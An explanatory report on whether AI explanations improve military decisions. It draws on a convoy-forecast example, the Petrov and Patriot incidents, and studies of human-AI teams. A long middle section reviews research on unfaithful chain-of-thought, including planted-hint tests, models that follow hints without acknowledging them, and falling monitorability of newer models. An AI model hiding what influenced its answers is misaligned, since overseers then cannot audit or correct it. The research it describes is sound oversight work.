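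The analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 520 easier rounds would have included it. The analysis covers 516. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would therefore count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

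The cadets were not told how the adviser identified aircraft, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was well tested. It hardly mattered whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

In another experiment, soldiers seem to have ignored the machine altogether. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to protect a patrol with a simulated remote-controlled gun (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried labels like those an AI would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference.

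The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and a study of 81 participants could have missed a small effect. But the cadets could also see for themselves whether the person was holding a rifle or a camera. The duty officer can't see the depot, so she has much less evidence to rely on if she ignores the forecast.

### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read about a large war in which the Army uses a new AI technology, and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The effect of each feature can therefore be estimated separately.

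On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and more when people kept some control and international rules applied. Explainability was not one of the nine features, so we can't use the survey to compare the effects of an explanation and better precision on trust.

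The scenarios also told officers the outcome, including the casualties, which no commander knows in advance. Trusting a system is also different from acting on it. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) argued that officers can approve technologies they don't trust. The duty officer might doubt the forecast and move the company anyway because her commander expects her to use the system.

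### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

The system had reported an attack by five American missiles and given its warning the highest possible reliability rating. Petrov said afterwards that he had doubted it because an American first strike would have involved far more missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing.

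A fuller explanation might not have helped him. Suppose the screen had added that a sensor had detected bright infrared sources above an American missile base, and that they matched the exhaust of a rocket. This would have correctly described why the alarm sounded, and made the false alarm more convincing. To expose the error, the explanation would have had to include the fact that sunlight at that angle could produce the same signal, and the designers can't have allowed for that properly or the alarm wouldn't have sounded.

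Petrov's reasoning worked because he compared the warning with what he knew from elsewhere. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a real attack with only five missiles would happen on one night in a million and the system would certainly detect it, but that the system also gives a false alarm of this kind on one night in a thousand. In a million nights, there would be one real attack and about a thousand false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be about one in a thousand.

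Petrov didn't have such numbers, and later said he had thought the odds were about even. His assumption about American strategy could also have been wrong, since a small first strike meant to disable the Soviet leadership would have looked much the same on his screen. Petrov, who is often cited as a model of refusing a machine, did so because he found its conclusion implausible, not because he hadn't seen its working.

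He also had a few minutes to think. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists shorter decision times, along with misplaced trust and loss of skills, among the ways AI could increase nuclear risk.

### A minute at the Patriot battery

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

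The crew that fired on the Tornado saw a symbol for an incoming missile, and the aircraft hadn't replied to an electronic identification query. British investigators found that the classification rules were too broad, that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery lacked the communications to see the wider air picture. The crew had about a minute to decide, and its training had favoured rote drills.

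People had written the Patriot's rules, so the system could in principle have explained its classification. The screen could have listed the track's speed, its descent and the missing reply. This accurate explanation would probably have confirmed the crew's belief that a missile was coming. A warning that friendly aircraft could also meet these criteria would have been more useful, but a crew that stopped to consider it would have risked being killed if the track was a missile.

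That line would have been more useful before the war, when engineers could have narrowed the rules and trainers could have included false alarms in the drills. On the day, a second radar's view of the same aircraft would probably have helped the crew more than an explanation from the first radar. And if a battery was set to fire automatically, an explanation would have had no effect unless somebody read it in time to intervene.

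### When the system is routine

During the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, which identifies targets by combining computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources. According to Kahn and colleagues, who draw on a Bloomberg report from March, information that used to take hours or days reached senior commanders in minutes, which helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

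Officially, people still make the decisions. A US-led declaration on military AI, which nearly sixty countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training personnel to understand these systems well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and avoid automation bias. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2023 that AI could make commanders' decisions faster and better.

The reported speeds don't show how long commanders spent on each target, what part language models played, what reasons appeared on the screen, or how many recommendations commanders rejected. The number of rejections matters most, because without it outsiders can't tell whether commanders checked the recommendations before agreeing with them.

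CIGI's *AI at War* describes an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza that marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The investigation reported that officers often approved targets in under twenty seconds, despite an error rate of about 10%. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about approval times were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted.

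If they are right, the most important decision was how confident the system had to be, and somebody made it before any individual target came up. An officer who then approved names under that rule had little left to refuse. Refusal may usually disappear this way, because nobody has to persuade each officer to trust the machine once a procedure sets when to follow it.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So the wariness in the Israeli experiment and the quick approvals reported from Gaza could both be real, since an experiment can't easily reproduce a long queue of targets or months of familiarity with the same system.

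My best guess is that refusal is common when a system is new and a mistake would kill people, and that it becomes rarer as people use the system.

The direct test would be to follow the same officers from their first week with a system to their fiftieth and count how many correct and how many incorrect recommendations they rejected.

### Asking the questions earlier

The 2025 report from CSET recommends five measures for units that use these systems. The convoy forecaster shows what each might mean in practice.

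| Measure | For the convoy forecaster |
|---|---|
| Set criteria for when and where to use the system | Use it only when there is recent imagery of both roads |
| Train and qualify operators | Test the duty officer on exercises that include false forecasts |
| Certify units continuously | Check the forecasts again after the enemy replaces its commander |
| Appoint a responsible AI officer | Give the headquarters someone to call when a forecast looks wrong |
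| Document incidents and harms | Record last week's missing convoy where other units can see it |

These measures move most of the questioning to a time when nobody is waiting for an answer, and none of them requires the system to explain tonight's forecast. A warning about the Patriot's rules would also have been most useful at such a time. Their weakness is that conditions change. CSET itself warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and an enemy has good reason to create such settings. Incident records will also be incomplete, because nobody can record a convoy that crosses unseen.

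Questioning a system's recommendation before acting on it takes time, and armies buy these systems largely to save time. Shereshevsky imagines a system that generates fifty targets a day, where a human-led process might find a hundred in a year. Officers would need almost seventeen hours a day to examine each of the fifty for twenty minutes, or about seventeen minutes if they spent twenty seconds on each. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that a slower side could lose the initiative.

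But some of that delay may be useful. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces have often held back from attacking every lawful target, partly because they lacked the capacity, and that AI is removing this limit. Chivvis and Kavanagh also think a slower discussion could be worthwhile if the AI made leaders consider options they had overlooked.

For a single decision, the officer can weigh what she might learn against the harm the delay might do. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that the forecast is faulty, in which case the real probability of a convoy is 0.1 instead of 0.8. As before, leaving the town unguarded when no convoy comes does one unit of harm, and letting a convoy through does four.

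If she moves the company without asking, the average harm is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. If she asks, and the account always reveals a fault when there is one, she moves only when the forecast is sound. The average harm is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.24, so asking reduces it by 0.10.

Asking also creates a chance, *d*, that the company arrives too late to stop a convoy. The probability that the forecast is sound and a convoy comes is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and missing the convoy does four units of harm, so the delay adds 2.56*d* units of expected harm. Asking is worthwhile only if *d* is below about 4%.

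She should ask if she has 48 hours left, because an hour of questions is very unlikely to make the company late. If she has only two hours, that hour could easily make it late, and she should probably move. Even the 4% is too high, because it assumes an explanation that exposes every fault. The explanations that Petrov and the Patriot crew could most easily have received would not have exposed the faults in their systems.

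## Whether a machine's stated reasoning is what produced its answer

The Patriot's software could have listed the rules behind its mistake about the Tornado, but a language model has no such rules. The duty officer can instead get its reasoning trace, which researchers usually call a *chain of thought* (CoT). Even if every fact in it is true, the recommendation may still depend on something that isn't in the trace.

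### How a trace can leave out what mattered

Suppose the headquarters' language model receives the reports about the depot and the bridge, along with an email in which the brigade commander tells a colleague that he expects the enemy on the northern road. The model generates the trace and then the answer, which depends on the reports and the email as well as on the trace. The email can therefore affect the answer directly. It can also affect the trace, for instance by causing the model to write more about the bridge. Nothing forces the trace to mention the email in either case.

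Training doesn't force a reasoning model to state everything that influenced its answer, because developers largely reward right answers whether or not the reasoning trace is complete. A complete list of influences would be unreadable anyway, since the calculation behind each word is spread over the whole network. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives this distributed processing as one reason traces diverge from the computation, and compares the divergence to the way people rationalise their own choices.

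Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, distinguish load-bearing reasoning traces, which constrain the answer, from decorative ones, which only accompany it. Long division on paper is load-bearing for most people, because they couldn't get the answer without it. If a pupil copies the answer from a neighbour and then fills in the working, that working is decorative, even if every line is correct.

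### Planting a hint

Researchers can't see directly what influenced an answer, so they plant an influence and look for it in the trace. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did it this way:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, say A. One hint states that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A.
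3. Keep the case only if the answer changes from C to A, because the hint then probably made the difference.
4. Check whether the second trace acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 100 answers and 40 of the traces acknowledge it, the model's rate is 40%.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggestion from a supposed expert, or a pattern in the position of the right answers, could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so length did not indicate candour. When further training rewarded models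 in a way that increased their use of hints, they acknowledged that use less than 2% of the time.

### The rates in 2026

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it. The rate also varied considerably with the kind of hint.

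| What the hint claimed | Share of traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading software expects this letter | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The commander's email most resembles the professor's opinion, which is one of the influences that traces leave out most often.

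These figures don't show that models have become more candid since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young thinks his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgment explain part of the difference. A second way of classifying the same traces raised his overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also reports a failure to reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. The project got close to the published acknowledgment rate only when it used an older model, Claude 3 Opus, to judge the traces. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than quoting any single rate.

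The Redwood post covers thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had written in documents published with its models that hint tests no longer worked, because newer models had largely stopped using the hints. The post finds that every Claude model still follows them, though the newer ones do so less, particularly when the hint is wrong. Open-weight models were the most likely to acknowledge the hints they followed. OpenAI's GPT-5 was fairly faithful, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, and they followed wrong hints more often than most models did. However, the newest closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the summary may have left out some mentions, and an officer who gets the same summary would miss them too.

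All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after the researchers dropped questions that the models sometimes got right without help. Even when a hint is right, failing to acknowledge it could mislead the officer about how much evidence she has. If the commander is right about the northern road and the model is repeating him, she will think that two separate judgments agree.

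The person deciding should also read the reasoning trace, not just the final reply. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces mentioned it and 0% of the final replies did.

### When the influence arrives in a file

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's own message, but in the headquarters, the model would find the commander's email by searching the files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026). They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with material that revealed somebody's leanings. The same material appeared either in the user's message or in the result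 of a search or other tool. Among the answers that followed those leanings, they counted how many had traces that recorded a decision to do so.

Every model recorded the decision less often when the material came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Traces were also less likely to record it when the model had to infer the leaning from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. The convoy case combines both conditions, although a forecast about trucks gives a model less opportunity to please the reader than a question about refugees does.

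Gema and colleagues tried instructing models to attribute everything they used to a source. The gap between the two channels narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed largely because the traces became less informative about material in the user's message. They also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers that followed the leanings. Given one transcript with such an answer and one without, it would rank the right one higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the traces as well as the answers added at most two points, and made no detectable difference when the material came from a tool.

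### Whether an omission proves much

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses a false account with an incomplete one. They took failed traces from three small models and replaced each trace with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those traces had some effect on the answers even though they left out the hint. The hint could also affect the answer through a trace that never mentioned it, as when the email makes the model dwell on the bridge. The sentences about the bridge then help to produce the forecast, but the reader can't tell why they are there.

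If a model leaves out a hint only because one short text can't fit everything, it should sometimes mention the hint in other attempts at the same question. Zaman and Srivastava sampled each question many times. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's opinion at least once in sixteen attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for answers hidden in data tags or marked with black squares. The objection therefore works well for some influences and badly for others. Still, the officer's staff could run the question sixteen times and read every trace for anything the first one left out.

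A model can use a simple clue such as "the answer is A" without writing out any steps, just as a person can. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes tests with harder clues. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers identified clues that the models couldn't use without writing out the steps, and examined 21,272 runs that included them. Only three runs plausibly had written reasoning that neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. A second model, which read the reasoning without seeing the clues, detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't.

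METR had to write a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and the models are now more than a year old. But the result makes sense when applied to the convoy. If the model has to work out an arrival time from distances, road speeds and fuel, the trace will probably show the real calculation. The trace is much less reliable for showing whether something as simple as the commander's opinion influenced the answer.

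Some researchers have looked for unfaithful traces without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on ordinary questions. In the convoy case, a model would contradict itself if it answered yes when the officer asked whether the northern road was more likely than the southern, and yes again when she asked the reverse, with a sensible argument each time. Models trained to reason did better but still weren't entirely faithful. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the traces a model wrote when it gave opposite answers to the same question. These traces were 96% as similar as traces that led to the same answer, and only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it sounds, because two traces about the same facts should look alike,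 and they could differ in just one decisive sentence.

### Breaking the trace to see what happens

The hint test can't show whether the rest of the trace affected the answer, so researchers test that by damaging the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's traces off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer is the same after one sentence as after six, the last five made no difference to it. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

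Lanham and colleagues also planted mistakes in a model's reasoning trace. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its trace to 20%, the model continued from there, got 6%, and picked a wrong option. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the benefit came from the words and not from the extra computing time. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their traces, perhaps because those models could solve the problems without them.

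Jia and Mu ran a similar test in 2026 on three small open models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning trace, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The figures for Google's Gemma-2-9B show the pattern.

| Questions | Answered correctly without interference | Followed the planted error |
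|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions on 29 subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The errors were numerical in the arithmetic questions and verbal in the others, so the rows are hard to compare. But when Jia and Mu planted numerical errors in harder, multi-step arithmetic, the model followed 64.5% of them. The harder a question was for the model, the more its answer depended on what it had written. A model trained in reasoning generally followed fewer errors.

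Jia and Mu are pessimistic about supervising models by reading their traces. They conclude that the trace reveals nothing about the answer on easy questions, and that on hard ones a mistake spreads before anyone can step in. The second problem matters less to an officer with 48 hours, because a mistake that produced the forecast appears in the trace and she can look for it before she moves anybody.

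Her staff could run the same test on the convoy trace by changing "41 trucks" to "12 trucks" and letting the model continue. If the forecast is still 0.8, the sentence about the trucks probably didn't affect it. If the forecast drops to 0.3, the number mattered. The model might also check the drone report and restore the 41, as she would want a sergeant to do. But none of these results would reveal the email's influence. Even a trace that affects the answer can omit the kind of influence the hint test is designed to catch, and a trace that mentions a hint may have no effect on the answer. Both tests also miss any influence that nobody thought to plant or remove.

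### What developers report, and whether looking inside helps

Developers often care less about faithfulness than about *monitorability*, meaning how much a person or program can learn about a model's behaviour from its trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, and concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the trace.

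Later designs might leave less written reasoning to read. Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which run text through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the calculation can happen before the next word appears. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts, who worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer read the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

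Reading the network's internal states could in theory supply a better account. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools for this, including the natural language autoencoder. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and found its causes by editing the prompt. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked another model to predict which edits would change the behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the three tools than it did from the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions stated the connection between them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests on models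 trained to hide something, so they may be better at revealing a concealed topic than at explaining a decision.

Asking the model to assess itself is easier. Young cites research showing that models can predict to some extent whether they will get a question right, and Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict better how an edit would change their own behaviour. Martin Keene, an IBM engineer, therefore went too far when he said on a Janes podcast that a model will score its own answer on any scale you choose, but that the score will be "a complete hallucination". Still, a model that can predict its behaviour may not be able to say what caused it, and training models to explain the causes gave mixed results.

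### Reading the officer's trace line by line

Much of the convoy trace is worth checking even if the forecast came mostly from the commander's email and the model would have written 0.8 whatever the reports contained. The trace's statements about the world are true or false regardless of what produced the forecast.

| In the trace | What her staff can check | What they still won't know |
|---|---|---|
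| The trucks rose from 12 to 41 | Open both drone reports and count | Whether the increase affected the 0.8 |
| Harvest trucks usually leave by evening | Ask somebody who has watched a harvest there | Whether the model would have dropped the forecast if this were false |
| Both signs preceded the last two crossings | Look up the dates, and any times the signs appeared and no convoy came | Whether the model used those cases or added them afterwards |
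| There is no recent imagery of the southern road | Read the drone log | What other gaps the trace leaves out |
| The probability is 0.8 | Redo any calculation that the trace shows | Where the number came from, if it shows none |

If these checks succeed, she has a sound argument for a convoy. But she can't treat the 0.8 as evidence beyond the reports, since it may be the commander's opinion in another form.

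The commander's absence from the trace is some evidence that his opinion didn't decide the forecast, but its strength depends on how often such influences appear in traces. Suppose his opinion decides 20 forecasts in every 100. If his influence appears in the traces for 40% of those, roughly the rate for the worst model in Young's test, it is missing from the other 12, and from the 80 forecasts he didn't influence. The chance that he decided a forecast whose trace doesn't mention him is then 12 in 92, or 13%, which is not much lower than the 20% she started with. At 90%, roughly the rate for the best model, the chance is 2 in 82, or about 2%. She probably doesn't know the rate for her own model, and rates measured on exam questions may not apply to convoys.

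If it occurs to her staff that the email may have influenced the forecast, they can test this directly by deleting it and running the question again, thirty times if the forecasts vary. If the forecast stays at 0.8, the email probably wasn't responsible for it. If it falls to 0.3, the officer should stop counting the model as a second opinion and ask the commander why he expects the northern road. On the same podcast, Sean Corbett said that intelligence analysts need "a repeatable, auditable process". This test comes closer to one than the trace does, because another headquarters could repeat it and compare the numbers.

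## Whether explanations improve decisions

The officer asked for an explanation because she expected it to help her decide better. Researchers test that expectation by giving one group of people a machine's recommendations alone, giving another group the same recommendations with explanations, and comparing how often each group decides correctly. On average, explanations have improved accuracy very little, and in several experiments they led people to accept more of the machine's mistakes.

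### More compliant or more discerning

Suppose the system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a convoy will cross tonight, and the officer either accepts the answer or goes with the opposite one. She can end up right by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *r* the share of its right answers that she accepts, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. Then

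team accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

A decision-maker might accept 80% of a machine's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones without explanations, but 92% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones with them. The effect on her accuracy depends on how often the machine is right.

| | Machine right 85% of the time | Machine right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
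| With an explanation | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The explanation changed her behaviour in the same way in both columns. She accepted more answers, both right and wrong, and became less discerning, with the gap between *r* and *w* shrinking from 20 points to 7. With the better machine this did no visible harm, because most of the extra answers she accepted were right. The explanation adds 0.12*a* to her accuracy through the extra right answers she accepts and subtracts 0.25(1 − *a*) through the extra wrong ones, so it raises her accuracy only if *a* is above about 0.68.

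An experimenter can therefore make explanations look useful by choosing an accurate machine. If the headquarters then moves the same system to a border where it is right only 60% of the time, the same explanations will do harm. With the better machine, an order to accept every answer would also have scored 0.85 without any explanations, higher than both figures in that column.

Most people who pair an officer with a machine hope for *complementary performance*, in which the two do better together than either would alone. To improve on the machine, the officer has to reject more of its wrong answers than its right ones. In 100 forecasts from the weaker machine, without explanations, she rejects 16 wrong answers and 12 right ones, so she improves on it slightly. With the stronger machine she rejects 6 wrong answers and 17 right ones, so the headquarters would have done better using the machine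 alone.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but under the earlier assumptions, a missed convoy does four times the harm of an unguarded town. If explanations mainly persuaded the officer to accept wrong forecasts of a quiet night, she could be right more often and still cause more harm.

Discernment is easiest to measure when the machine is right exactly half the time. The formula for accuracy then reduces to ½ × (1 + *r* − *w*), where *r* and *w* are the shares of right and wrong answers a person accepts, so accepting more answers doesn't by itself improve accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses this design. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Four of the answers were wrong, so a participant who trusted all eight would judge only four correctly. Some participants saw the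 model's reasoning trace, and others saw a summary of it.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis of experiments from before the spread of chatbots. It covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, machines alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, it uses *Hedges' g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

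People with a machine's help did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the machine working alone. In terms of performance alone, it would have been better on average to use only the stronger of the two.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the machine performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the machine by 0.54 when the machine was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used a machine with 73% accuracy on two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the machine, still below the machine's 73%. When telling birds apart, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the machine.

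Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule advice about it. If so, an officer's ability to tell when a recommendation is wrong may come mostly from what she knows about the border, and an explanation can help only as far as it lets her use that knowledge.

They also sorted the results by whether participants had received an explanation.

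| | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation (228 results) | +0.65 | −0.21 |
| Explanation (142 results) | +0.62 | −0.25 |

The differences between the rows are much smaller than the uncertainty in each figure. Showing people the machine's confidence made no significant difference either. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide the work. Only three of the experiments they reviewed had assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance. In one of these, software classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and sent the rest to people. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the software alone.

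However, this is fairly weak evidence about the effect of explanations, because many of the results in the two rows come from different experiments, with different tasks, participants and machines. If researchers tend to add explanations when a task is hard, for example, a real benefit might not show up in the comparison.

### The explanation against the bare answer

A cleaner method uses only experiments in which one group saw the recommendation and another saw the same recommendation with an explanation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to nine articles on classification tasks.

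Schemmer and colleagues compared people who had a machine recommendation and an explanation with two other groups: people who had no help and people who had only the recommendation. Those with both did better than people with no help, with an average effect size of 0.59 across 33 comparisons and 5,083 participants, but most or all of that benefit could come from the recommendation. Adding an explanation to the recommendation had an average effect of 0.07. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so the average effect could be a small harm or a modest benefit.

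The effect also varied between experiments. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. So although the average is near zero, explanations may help a good deal in some settings and do real harm in others, and a headquarters can't tell from the average which to expect from its own system.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) repeated the analysis with 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, explanations added only small gains over recommendations alone. Gains tended to be larger in experiments at higher risk of bias from weak design or reporting, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Haag also compared scores for each input, counterfactuals and past examples, and found no significant difference between them. The officer's choice between a list of factors and the case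 of 12 March may therefore matter less than designers hope, at least for the average user.

### What happened in individual trials

An average can't show how people used the explanations, so the individual trials are more informative. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), by Alufaisan and colleagues, used the simplest design. Some participants made decisions alone, some received a machine's prediction, and some received the prediction with the rule behind it. One of the two tasks was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The predictions tended to help, but adding the rules brought no clear further benefit. This study also produced the comparison in the 2022 synthesis in which explanations did the most harm.

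Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, thought earlier experiments had been unfair in a different way, because the machines were much better than the participants. Participants then do best by obeying the machine, so explanations have little chance to produce complementary performance, in which person and machine together do better than either alone. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose machines about as accurate as their participants. The participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, and answered questions from the American law school entrance exam.

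The study tested fourteen forms of machine help across the three tasks. In three of these, people saw only the machine's answer and its confidence. In the others they also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that counted most, or reasons written by a human expert. Some versions explained only the machine's top answer, while others also gave the case for the runner-up. The teams achieved complementary performance, but explanations didn't increase it beyond what the confidence score alone had achieved. Explanations made people more likely to accept the machine's answer whether or not it was right, as in the officer's example, where *r* and *w* rose together.

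The figure of 0.07 does not include the trial by Bansal and colleagues. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, so by their definition the trial had no group that received a recommendation alone. Someone who considers confidence scores separate from explanations would see the trial as one of the best tests of explanations.

Compliance plausibly rises because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and accept its advice without examining the explanation closely. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier work in which explanations increased compliance even when their content was random, much as the empty reason did in the photocopier study.

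Their own experiment shows how the gains and losses can cancel out. They recruited 121 people online, with no lending experience required, and asked them to decide whether to grant twelve loans on a peer-to-peer lending platform. The model gave the right advice on eight loans and the wrong advice on four. One group received only the advice, another also saw the weight the model gave each item, such as income or credit score, and a third saw the model's predicted profit or loss from lending.

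| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | about 80% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Advice and weights | about 82% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| Advice and predicted profit or loss | 83.8% | 70.9% | 65.5% |

When people saw the predicted profit or loss, they followed right advice about 4 percentage points more often and wrong advice about 9 percentage points more often. The advice was right twice as often as it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Someone who saw only the net result in the last column would conclude that the explanation did nothing. The increase in following wrong advice could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and Jakubik and colleagues call the study a pilot.

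The extra compliance came mostly from loans on which the model predicted a loss. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, because people generally dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. The prediction may have frightened people into agreeing without helping them judge whether it was right. The convoy system could have the same effect on the officer if it added "expected cost of inaction: 200 tonnes of fuel delivered to the enemy".

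An explanation can also make people worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones without making them more likely to follow recommendations. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see how the model worked, including how much each square foot or bathroom added to the price, while others saw only its estimate. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

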